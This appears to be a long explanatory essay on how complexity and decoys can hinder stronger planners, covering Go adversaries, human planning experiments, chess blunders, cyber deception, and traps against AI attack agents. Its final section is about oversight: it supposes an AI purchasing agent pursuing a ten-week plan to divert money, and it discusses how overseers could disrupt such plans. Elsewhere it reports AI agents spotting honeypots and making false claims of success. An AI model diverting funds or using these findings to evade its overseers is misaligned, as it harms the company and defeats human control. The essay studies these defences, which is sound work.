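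The transformer had no special training on rings, so it tests only whether the type of network causes the weakness. It was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans. The original adversary still beat it occasionally without any further training. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect the shared training method, in which a program plays only against itself.

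The defences made attacks harder. Two more adversaries beat the program produced by the nine-round defence in 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that combines both designs. It resisted rings better but still misjudged some.

The newest version in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their win rates may not apply to the program of 2026. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still handle poorly.

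### What it costs to find a weakness

The adversary had advantages that weaker players often lack. It could play as many games as it needed against an exact copy of KataGo and use KataGo's own network to predict replies. KataGo also did not repair its weaknesses during the contest, as Libratus did.

An adaptive opponent could make the tactic much less useful. After Wu added positions from one cyclic adversary to KataGo's training, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, so finding a new attack took about eighteen times as much compute as learning to stop it. The defender still has to lose some games first, or find the weakness itself, and each repair works only until someone finds another variation.

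Copying a known attack is much easier than discovering one, as Pelrine's games against the original KataGo showed. The defences also made copying harder for him. When he imitated the adversary that had beaten the December 2023 version, he needed over twenty attempts to win a game at 512 visits. When he copied the next adversary's larger rings, he beat the same version on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. In both cases, he could study the adversary's games beforehand and try again after each loss.

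## Experiments on people: how far they look ahead and when they err

KataGo's blind spot for rings shows that a position can be hard for a strong player and easy for a weak one. Experiments can test whether people have similar weaknesses, and whether difficult positions raise the stronger player's error rate more than the weaker player's. Researchers can't look up how far ahead a person searches, as they can with a program's settings, so they have to infer it from the moves the person chooses.

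### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far more than most laboratory planning tasks.

The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, follows the most promising line first and drops moves that look poor. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds random noise to its scores and leaves out some patterns on each move. The researchers estimated each person's planning depth from the length of the program's main line, counting both sides' moves. For 40 people playing each other, the program correctly predicted about 41% of moves it had not been fitted to.

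In the learning experiment, 30 people played computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in total. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth also rose by almost one ply over 100 games.

The researchers put the depth at four to six plies, but this estimate is less certain than the increase in depth. The fitted program often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. People also plan later moves more loosely than the first few.

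Deeper planning did not always improve play. In an experiment with 30 people and limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people planned about 0.6 plies deeper with the longest limit than with the shortest, but played no better. According to the fitted program, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit. An opponent may therefore gain as much from creating positions where something is easy to overlook as from pushing a consequence one ply further away.

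People can also adjust how far they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used gem-collecting puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At every level, most people's initial plans best matched those of a planner with just enough depth to solve the puzzle. A modest delay may therefore make people think further ahead instead of defeating them, although these puzzles had no opponent trying to mislead people. Unfamiliarity may be harder to overcome. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people approach a new game with quick, shallow simulations, in contrast to a search of about five plies based on experienced four-in-a-row players.

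### A small prize in front of a large one

Economists often study foresight with race games, which have a simple winning strategy that players can find by reasoning backwards from the end. In *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, Mantovani (2012) gave 96 students a version in which two players start at position 1 and take turns moving forward by one to six positions. The first to reach 66 wins 100 points. A player who reaches 59 can guarantee a win, because the opponent must then move to a position from 60 to 65, all within one move of 66. The same reasoning applies to 52, 45 and every seventh position back to 3, so the first player can win by moving to 3 and then landing on each of these positions in turn.

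In the first four games, about 80% of the players who could have moved onto the winning path at the start failed to do so, compared with 83% expected from random moves. Most players found the path only within about the last 21 positions before the prize. They spent about ten seconds on each decision until position 40 and about thirty seconds around position 50.

Half the students played a version with an extra prize of 30 points for reaching position 40. This was a trap, because the opponent could then move to 45 and guarantee winning the 100 points. Most players worked out how to win the small prize before working out how to win the large one. The trap also slowed their learning. In the last four of eight games, around 40% of players in the simple version played perfectly. In the version with the trap, practice hardly reduced errors on the path to the large prize until players had passed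 the small one.

Some players might have pursued the small prize because they expected to win both. To check this, Mantovani paid players a bonus for correctly announcing which prize they would win, with a larger bonus for earlier announcements. A player who had solved the whole game would have had good reason to announce the large prize immediately. But players usually announced the small prize first, which suggests that they had not yet seen how to win the large one.

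This resembles Berliner's positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain because it doesn't search far enough ahead to find a larger one. The experimenter placed the distraction here, but an opponent who knew the whole path could profit from one like it.

High stakes do not prevent these errors. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) examined more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants systematically departed from the best strategy, and a model with limited foresight explains their departures well. Experience helps, however. *Experience and insight in the race game* (2010) found that players learn to reason backwards from the end and can apply this to a related game, so a trick that works on a beginner may soon stop working.

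### Exploiting opponents who seem short-sighted

Rampal tested whether people take advantage of such beginners, using his game with a box of nine items. Going second guarantees a win, but going first pays more if the opponent makes a mistake. Of 154 students, 74 practised for twelve rounds. The share of these 74 who asked to go first fell from 78.4% in the first round to 2.7% by the end.

Rampal then mixed the two groups for eight rounds and told everyone whether their opponent had practised. The practised players asked to go first significantly more often against beginners than against each other. In the first two mixed rounds, going first earned an average of 216 units and going second earned 194. The beginners then improved, and going second became the better choice.

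In another experiment, with thirteen items, the practised players were not told how experienced their opponents were and saw only how each one had just done against a computer that played perfectly. They were again more likely to go first against opponents who had lost, and going first against these opponents earned more on average over all the mixed rounds. People can therefore build a useful opponent model from a single game. In both experiments, however, the better planners were exploiting the worse ones.

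People in losing positions also tended to delay the end of the game, as Rampal's model predicts for experts. Both beginners and practised players most often removed only one item. This may have been partly habit, because they did the same with five items left, when even the most short-sighted opponent in Rampal's model would respond correctly.

### Difficulty, skill and time in chess endgames

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) measured human errors on a much larger scale. It used chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of every move under perfect play. A blunder is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The data cover 24.6 million decisions by online players, most of them amateurs, and 880,000 by strong tournament players. The study excluded lost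 positions, where no move can make the result worse.

The study's main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. It tested how well blunder potential, the players' ratings and the time left on the clock could predict whether an online player would blunder. Half the decisions in each test were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

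| Information used | Correct predictions, different positions | Correct predictions, exact position held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% | – |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% | – |
| Players' ratings | 55% | 62% |
| Time left | 53% | 54% |
| Ratings and time | – | 63% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% | – |

Across different positions, difficulty was by far the best predictor of errors, and adding ratings and time did not improve the prediction. Raising blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering a player's rating from 1800 to 1200. A player rated 1800 would almost always beat one rated 1200, but both face difficult positions over a whole game. Ratings became much more informative when the researchers compared players in the same position.

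For complexity inflation, the important question is how the ratio of the two players' error rates changes. Anderson and his co-authors found that a simple formula roughly fits the data. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and β is the blunder potential, the error rate is

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best values of c are about 15 for the online players and 100 for the tournament players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the formula gives error rates of 6.3% for the online players and 1.0% for the tournament players. At 0.9, the rates are 37.5% and 8.3%, so the ratio of the weaker group's error rate to the stronger group's falls from about six to four and a half. This would favour the weaker side slightly, but the two groups are not directly comparable because the online games allowed only three minutes per player.

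The comparison within each group is better evidence. There, a higher rating reduced errors by nearly the same proportion at every level of blunder potential, so more dangerous positions increased the errors of stronger and weaker players by about the same factor. This leaves the odds in the error race unchanged.

The weaker player has a better chance if the danger falls mainly on the opponent's turns. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8. So a difference in difficulty can outweigh a large difference in both skill and time. The weaker player still has to create that difference, and a strong opponent will try to avoid it.

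### Positions where stronger players err more

Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times in the online games, so Anderson and colleagues could compare how players of different ratings handled the same position. In most positions, as expected, stronger players made fewer mistakes. But among the most common positions, they found several where the error rate hardly changed with rating and several "skill-anomalous" ones where it rose.

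Deliberate risk-taking does not seem to explain these errors. In each skill-anomalous example shown, the player to move had a forced win and could at worst end up with a draw, so there was nothing to gain by giving up the win. Stronger players may have learned a rule that is usually right but fails in these positions. The errors would then be a human counterpart to KataGo's blind spot, but we cannot tell from the data what the players were thinking.

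These positions more than meet the condition for complexity inflation, because the stronger player errs more often in them than the weaker one. If a whole contest consisted of such decisions, the weaker player would be more likely to win the error race.

The anomaly concerns only one move in a particular position, though, and a real game contains many other decisions. To exploit it, the weaker player would have to know the position, reach it with the opponent to move, and avoid losing on the way. Making the game generally more complicated would be a poor way to reach such a position. The examples also come from fast games between online players, and masters might not make the same errors.

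### What makes a choice hard

Salant and Spenkuch studied which features of a move make people misjudge it. They gave nearly 4,000 chess players 25 endgame positions each and asked whether a particular move in each position would win, draw or lose. Answers were significantly less accurate when the forced checkmate was further away and when the opponent had more possible replies.

The same pattern appeared in about 227 million endgame choices by nearly a quarter of a million experienced online players. People were less likely to choose a winning move if it was complex and more likely to choose a losing move if it was complex. The best explanation was satisficing, in which a person considers moves one at a time and plays the first that seems good enough. The alternative is that people compare the moves they consider and pick the best. The data ruled this out for more than 80% of players with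 at least a thousand recorded choices.

A player who satisfices, taking the first move that seems good enough, may never examine the best move if a tempting one comes to mind first. An opponent could exploit this by offering a tempting move that is refuted only many moves later. Adding options may do little. In an earlier version of their study, Salant and Spenkuch found no evidence that having more moves to choose from led to worse decisions, after controlling for the quality of those moves. A distant refutation therefore seems to do more harm than extra options, both to people and to search programs.

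In the earlier version, Salant and Spenkuch also report that skill and time each reduce the harm from complexity, and that each helps more when the player also has the other. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports that less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. A weaker player who seeks sharp tactics against a stronger one is therefore probably choosing the wrong kind of difficulty, as players who faced chess programs also learned.

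### Using up the opponent's time

Players also take longer over difficult choices. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) analysed online blitz games between players rated at least 2000. Players thought longest when an engine rated the best move only about a tenth of a pawn above the second best, and they generally spent less time as the gap grew. A player can therefore use up an opponent's time by offering several moves of nearly equal value. Choosing the wrong one does the opponent little harm, so the benefit comes later, when the opponent has less time for a decision that matters.

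*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) estimates how large that benefit could be. The researchers trained two programs to imitate human moves, one with information about the clock and one without. When players were critically short of time, the program without clock information played better than they did by 14.9 hundredths of a pawn per move, while the other came within 1.4 hundredths of the human level.

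The researchers then took 183,426 positions in which human players had been short of time and changed the second program's clock input to show plenty of time. The program had matched the human blunder rate with the real clock times, but with the changed ones its rate fell to 9.0%. This suggests that lack of time caused many of the blunders, but the result comes from a simulation, not from giving the same players more time in the same positions.

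In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter compared professional players' moves with an engine's choices and found that faster decisions tended to be better, even after allowing for complexity and time pressure. This doesn't mean that hurrying improves play, since players probably decide quickly when the right move is clear. An opponent's long pause may therefore be a sign that a complication is working.

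### When players choose the risk themselves

In most of these studies, the researchers or the course of the game determined how hard the decisions were. Carow and Witzig (2024), in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, come closer to studying complexity that players choose. They measured the risk of each move in the chess World Cups from 2013 to 2023 by how much the resulting position depended on the opponent's reply. Tied World Cup matches continue with faster games, so they could estimate the effect of time pressure on the same players.

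Less time led players to choose safer moves. Players took more risks after a mistake or in a worse position, which is when complexity inflation should appeal to them most. The second finding is a correlation, and it does not show that taking risks improved their results. Players in worse positions may also take more risks because they have few safe moves left.

The results of Leela's odds games don't settle the matter either, because the player who complicated those games was the better planner. Anderson and his co-authors leave open whether even strong players steer their opponents towards positions with a high blunder potential. A direct test would randomly assign weaker players to complicate or simplify the same starting positions against stronger opponents, then compare both sides' errors and the results.

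## Defended computer systems: decoys, moving targets and obscured code

Researchers in computer security came close to running such a test when they randomly assigned professional hackers to networks with or without decoys and compared how far each group got. Intruders have to plan because the first machine they break into is usually only a step towards the data they want. Like the short-sighted player in Kroer and Sandholm's games, they see only part of the way, and defenders can make the part they don't see more complicated. Defenders also have an advantage that chess players lack, because they built the network and know which parts of it are fake.

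### How defenders complicate an attack

*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) describes three kinds of false target. Honeypots look valuable or easy to attack, so that an intruder stays long enough for the defender to learn something. Decoys are simpler and more numerous imitations of a network's real machines. Honeytokens include false passwords and links.

Defenders can also keep changing a network's addresses and configurations (moving-target defence), respond slowly to suspicious visitors to waste their time (a tarpit), or rewrite a program so that it does the same job but is harder to analyse (obfuscation). Each measure affects an intruder's planning differently.

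| Defence | Main effect on the intruder's planning |
|---|---|
| Simple decoy machines | Add options, because there are more targets to check |
| Honeypots that respond like real machines | Delay consequences, because an intruder may work for hours before reaching a dead end |
| False passwords and files | Mislead evaluation, because worthless items look valuable |
| Changing addresses | Mislead evaluation, because what the intruder learned earlier is no longer true |
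| Tarpits | Delay consequences in time, but not in the number of steps |
| Obfuscated code | Adds options, if it creates more paths through the program for a tool to examine |

Defenders can also disguise real machines as decoys. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) describes a simulated hacking task that combines this with decoys made to look real.

Slowing an intruder down has a limited effect on lookahead. By the formula log N / log b, if there are ten options at each step, a tenfold slowdown makes a full search only one step shallower.

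Changing a machine's address also does less to hide it than one might expect. An intruder looking for one particular machine among 256 addresses needs 128.5 probes on average, and never more than 256, if the machine stays where it is. If the machine moves to a random address after every probe, the average only doubles, to 256, although there is a 37% chance that the intruder still hasn't found it after 256 probes. The larger benefit is that an address may be out of date before the intruder can use it.

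A defender can do better by predicting where the intruder will look. *LLM* (2026) (short for "LSTM look-ahead moving target defence", not "large language model") uses a neural network trained on past scans to decide where to move machines. In a test network with 8 machines among 256 addresses, an attacker found fewer machines than under the rival methods. Against an attacker who scanned at random, it did only about as well as an existing method that moves machines randomly, because random scans can't be predicted.

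### An attack in four steps

Suppose an attack takes four steps. At each step, the intruder sees five plausible targets, only one of which leads further, and needs an hour to check each. The intruder checks them in random order and finds the right one on the third try on average, so the whole attack takes an average of 12 hours. The defender then adds decoys at every step.

| Decoys at each step | Expected time if a decoy wastes 1 hour | Expected time if a decoy wastes 8 hours | Chance of touching no decoy |
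|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 12 hours | 100% |
| 1 | 14 hours | 28 hours | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22 hours | 92 hours | 0.08% |

On average, the intruder tries half of the decoys at each step before finding the right target. With n decoys per step that each waste d hours, the attack takes 12 + 2 × n × d hours. Doubling the number of targets therefore less than doubles the time if the intruder can dismiss a decoy as quickly as a real dead end. A decoy that takes a day's work to dismiss is far more effective.

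The effort grows so slowly because the intruder learns at each step whether the choice was right. If every wrong choice led to further plausible choices, and the intruder discovered the mistake only at the end, they would have to search whole paths. With five targets at each of four steps, there are 625 paths, and finding the right one takes 313 attempts on average. With ten targets at each step, there are 10,000 paths, and the average rises to about 5,000 attempts, roughly sixteen times as many.

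Even a few simple decoys are useful as alarms, because a legitimate user has no reason to touch one. One decoy per step adds only two hours to the attack, but about 94% of intruders will touch at least one.

### Professional hackers on a network full of decoys

In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed an experiment with more than 130 red-teamers, professionals who attack computer systems to test their security. Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. In half the conditions, the network also had 50 decoys, which looked almost the same as real machines in a scan but did not respond to anything else, so every attack on them failed. The researchers told some participants that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

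Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results for 123 of the participants. The second row of the table gives the average number of successful attacks that participants reported. The third row gives the average number of alerts from attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows vulnerability, on real machines.

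| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successes reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Participants targeted an average of 22.8 real machines on networks with decoys and 32.0 on networks without them. On the networks with decoys, more than half of the commands that included a machine's address included a decoy's address. As in the worked example, the decoys were very good alarms, because every participant who faced them set one off before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

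Telling people about the deception did not help them avoid it. Informed participants touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because some went looking for the deception. Only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the uninformed, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues took this as a sign that the informed group had made less progress, and saw no evidence that the warning led them to avoid decoys. The warning could also make people doubt real machines. The only participant who correctly identified any decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes, and reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

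The warning had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys, although some participants still blamed decoys for their failures. In a summary of the same study, *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) notes that red-teamers who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

Random assignment and professional participants make this better evidence than most match records. However, the researchers made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, and several of the reported differences only just reach significance. Participants also had one day, while more than half said their usual engagements last a week or longer, so the experiment provides little evidence about patient attackers. But the decoys were crude, and more convincing ones might have wasted more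 time. In *The Moonraker Study*, a separate controlled experiment, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on individual machines was effective at preventing participants from completing a specific data theft.

No human defender took part in the red-team exercise. The decoys hindered skilled attackers without anyone having to plan further ahead than the attackers did.

### Programs with too many paths

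Attackers also study software, for example to copy a secret method, remove a licence check or find a fault. One of their tools is symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and follows both sides of every branch that depends on it. Twenty such branches in a row can give about a million paths, and thirty about a billion, so the work grows exponentially, as in a game tree.

Code can look more complicated without having more paths. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) describes several common ways to disguise code, including opaque predicates, which are conditions that look like real choices but always give the same result. These can mislead a human reader without changing the real choices a tool faces.

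Banescu, Collberg and colleagues, in *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks*, tested obfuscation methods on more than 5,000 programs. Many existing methods offered little protection against symbolic execution, including virtualization, which translates a program into instructions for an invented machine. In their example, a program that only checks whether a number from 0 to 255 is above 127 has two paths however heavily its code is disguised, and random inputs would soon find both. The researchers then tried transformations that change a program's behaviour in small, acceptable ways, and these made symbolic execution ineffective in practice.

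*How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (2019) also targets the exploration of paths. It reports severe damage to symbolic execution with very little slowdown of the protected program, but symbolic execution is only one kind of attack tool. Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Report*, report that leading commercial and academic methods are vulnerable to many kinds of automated attack. According to *Loki*, a version of the same work, protections that concentrate on one attack technique let an attacker switch to a more effective one. Similarly, chess traps that confused plain Monte Carlo search were easy for minimax.

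Another automated technique, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. *Fuzzification* (Jung, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents ways to hinder fuzzing while keeping the slowdown in ordinary use within a limit the developer chooses. The paper reports that these methods reduced the number of crashes fuzzers found in real programs by 93.0% and the number of bugs they found in a standard test set by 67.5%.

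In *AntiFuzz* (2019), Güler, Aschermann and colleagues tried to make attacks take more computing and human time. A review, It Will Never Work in Theory's *AntiFuzz* (2022), reports that when they applied all their countermeasures, four leading fuzzers missed every bug those fuzzers had previously found. The bugs were still in the programs, so an attacker with a different method might find them.

*Chaff Bugs* (2018) instead adds thousands of bugs that are meant to be impossible to exploit. A skilled attacker can find plenty of apparent weaknesses but then has to spend time working out whether any can be exploited.

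### Decoys against AI agents

Researchers have also tested decoys on AI agents that plan and carry out attacks by themselves. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) used decoys that adapt to what the agent does. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used decoys planned in advance and sent any attacker that took the bait to an isolated copy of the application. The table shows how often agents broke into the real target.

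| Study | Attacking models | No defence | Fixed decoys alone | The study's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSnare* | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.3 | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| *AgentTrap* | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | – | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in the attack program ARTEX | 35 of 58 | – | 0 of 51 |

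In the AgentSnare tests, agents had three attempts at each target, and 13 fixed decoys and traps together made no difference to the number of break-ins. The agents ignored six because these did not fit what they were looking for, and dropped another five after one or two checks. In the other two cases, the agents already had a working attack and carried on with it.

AgentSnare instead builds a fake computer system piece by piece as the agent explores it, and keeps a record so the details stay consistent. A small language model (four billion parameters) writes each new piece. To train it, the researchers generated several fakes at each point, simulated an attacker's response to each, and kept the one most likely to hold the attacker's attention. The real target stayed reachable throughout, but half of the agents' actions went to the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims to have completed the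 attack relied on false evidence.

This is some of the best evidence that a weaker system can mislead stronger planners. In a separate test, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash broke into 6 of 15 applications when they had no defence. It broke into three when the small model defended them without special training, one when the stronger general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna defended them, and none when the small model had been trained. These differences are only a few applications, but they suggest that a good model of the opponent can make up for a lack of general ability.

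AgentTrap was much less effective. Of the eight break-ins it prevented, five were by DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in two of the eight agent programs tested. Claude Opus 4.8 broke in on all nine attempts without a defence and on eight of nine against AgentTrap.

Roh and colleagues' results show that a defence can succeed without making an attack harder. In 26 of the ARTEX runs, the attack worked, but only on the isolated copy. The defence usually identified ARTEX within its first few requests and sent it to the copy before it could do any damage. The researchers didn't test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well.

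In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared decoys with an ordinary repair, using a mock application that leaked a real access key. A small model with four billion parameters stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. Closing the leak reduced thefts to zero, with or without a false key planted in its place, but the false key also let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, a somewhat larger model had ignored decoys placed elsewhere and gone straight to the leaked key. Decoys therefore seem to work best when they are placed where an attacker has to look.

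Fixed traps can still waste an agent's effort. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added misleading hints, false results and decoy pages to web-security puzzles and tested GPT-5 and several open models. Agents that still solved a puzzle typically took 20 more turns, while most successful runs without traps took 10 to 30 in total. Traps designed purely to waste time rarely changed the outcome. Traps that drew the agent towards a false goal did more harm. They eliminated about half or more of GPT-OSS 120B's successes but hardly affected Gemma-4 31B.

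These findings go out of date quickly. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky reported in 2025 that they had complete success protecting eleven practice machines with decoys and traps designed for language models. A year later, the AgentSnare tests used fixed defences, some of them taken from that work, and these stopped no attacks. The targets also differed, so better models may explain only part of the change.

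*Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that the first decoys for AI agents, in 2024, relied on planted instructions, which developers increasingly train models to resist. The newer results may not last either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but neither they nor Roh and colleagues tested these models as attackers.

### What complexity costs the defender

Every decoy is another system that someone has to install, watch and repair, and it can have faults. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws in widely used decoy software that let an attacker disable one kind of decoy and falsify the reports from another. They also cite a survey of 7,605 honeypots on the internet, 27% of which had not been updated in the previous 31 months. Ghifiardi found two security problems in the decoy experiment's monitoring system. Bridges and Mitchell (2025), in *SoK*, describe a long-standing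 conflict between making a honeypot convincing and keeping it safe, because a convincing one has to let an intruder do more.

Complexity can also hide an intrusion. If addresses keep changing, an analyst has to work out which machine each old record refers to. In the red-team experiment, the decoys produced an average of about 12,000 alerts for each uninformed participant and nearly 20,000 for each informed one. Such alerts are more reliable than most, but someone still has to find the important ones. Banescu and colleagues point out that malware writers also use obfuscation to keep their code from being understood.

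Software that resists fuzzing also hinders independent researchers who look for faults in order to report them, an objection raised in *It Will Never Work in Theory*. Stronger obfuscation can make a program too slow to be practical.

In return, the defender may gain only time. Ten copies of an automated attacker working in parallel can cancel out a tenfold slowdown, and software does not get discouraged as the red-teamers did. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent page, then opened a decoy 133 seconds into the attack. Extra options that would exhaust a person may delay such an attacker by only a couple of minutes. Delay protects a network only if the defender uses it to notice the attack and respond.

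Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues' AI agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots without special guidance and 97% after the researchers explained what the telltale signs meant, although the agents saw nearly the same evidence in both cases.

In the four-step example with five decoys per step, an intruder who could recognise and avoid 19% of the decoys would have a 0.2% chance of touching none, while one who could avoid 97% would have a 74% chance. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the agents had to probe a honeypot to identify it, and probing can itself raise an alarm. Adaptive decoys may also be harder to recognise. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, Cordeiro and colleagues' decoy-aware attacker, the attacker still did not break into any real target.

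### The defender's private map

The defender can avoid some of this complexity. An administrator with a list of the decoys can ignore them, while an intruder has to check each one. This knowledge gives a weaker defender the extra foresight it needs, and because it comes from having built the system, the defender does not have to search further ahead than the attacker. Software developers can gain a similar advantage. Jung and colleagues propose that they test the ordinary version of a program and release only a version that resists fuzzing, so that finding bugs remains as easy for them as before.

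Roh and colleagues' first experiment comes close to isolating the value of access to the source code, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the attacker and the planner of the defence, and only the defending copy could read the application's code. Planning took 7 to 16 minutes per application and cost a little over two dollars. However, the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the source code, since the defence also included automatic rerouting, and the researchers had developed the defence on these same tasks.

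The defence could work with an incomplete map. In the CVE-Bench tasks that ARTEX attacked, the defender's plan named the vulnerable part of the program in only 22 of 39 cases. In six of the missed cases, ARTEX had broken in without the defence, but with it ARTEX set off another decoy or rule first each time. An attacker who went straight to the weakness might have got through.

Decoys can also fool legitimate users who don't know which parts of a system are fake. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key but chose a false one it found, and the system cut it off. Roh and colleagues' system never wrongly rerouted the simple program that stood in for ordinary visitors, but that program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. A real user misclassified as an attacker would have stayed on the fake copy indefinitely.

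The map can also leak to an attacker. In seven of Roh and colleagues' runs, an attacker that controlled the isolated copy could see its components' internal names, which differed from those in the real system.

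## Could overseers use complexity against a more capable AI system?

Network defenders can use fake machines to complicate an intruder's work because they know which ones are fake. Overseers, the people or institutions that must check, approve or correct what an AI system does, might try something similar. If a system can plan only a limited distance ahead, they could keep its environment so complex or changeable that a long harmful plan would probably fail. They would not have to plan better than the system, as long as the harmful plan depended on events too far ahead for the system to plan for.

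### The best case for the proposal

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's purchasing and starts a ten-week plan to divert money. Unlike chess players, its overseers can change the rules, such as who approves payments or where the company keeps its records. They can make these changes in secret, after the agent has committed to its plan. If there is a 20% chance each week that a change ruins the plan, a plan fixed at the start has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of surviving all ten weeks.

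A more general argument comes from the physics of chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow so quickly that nobody can predict the details for long. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that this limit applies at any level of intelligence, because uncertainty at the scale of atoms can soon affect large objects. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes an estimate that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with every collision. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 4.3 collisions (log 1000 / log 5). A game program's lookahead also grows only logarithmically with its search budget.

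AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think that intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, people with specialised AI tools might compete with a much more intelligent system over long periods. AI Impacts doubts this because leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would also explain the data, and because intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic conditions.

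A planner can also adjust as it goes instead of predicting everything. Nobody can forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead, but AI Impacts points out that people can partly control it by seeding clouds if they keep adjusting. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that skilled players can keep scoring by keeping the ball on paths they can manage. If the purchasing agent notices each change and loses only that week's work, its plan takes 12.5 weeks on average instead of failing 89% of the time.

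*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos is too broad, since it would apply equally to human planners. Natural unpredictability therefore gives overseers no special advantage, but they do gain one from changes they make in secret, because they know what they have changed.

### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

The proposal assumes that AI systems fail once a task becomes complex enough. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by researchers at Apple in June 2025, seemed to show this. It compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, with similar models that do not. The researchers used puzzles they could enlarge one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's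 agent unless their own agent is there too.

On small puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. An overseer might conclude that adding enough pieces will stop any planner.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the models' failures to the test. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the full list would be longer than the models could write in one answer. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the scoring still counted them as failures by the model.

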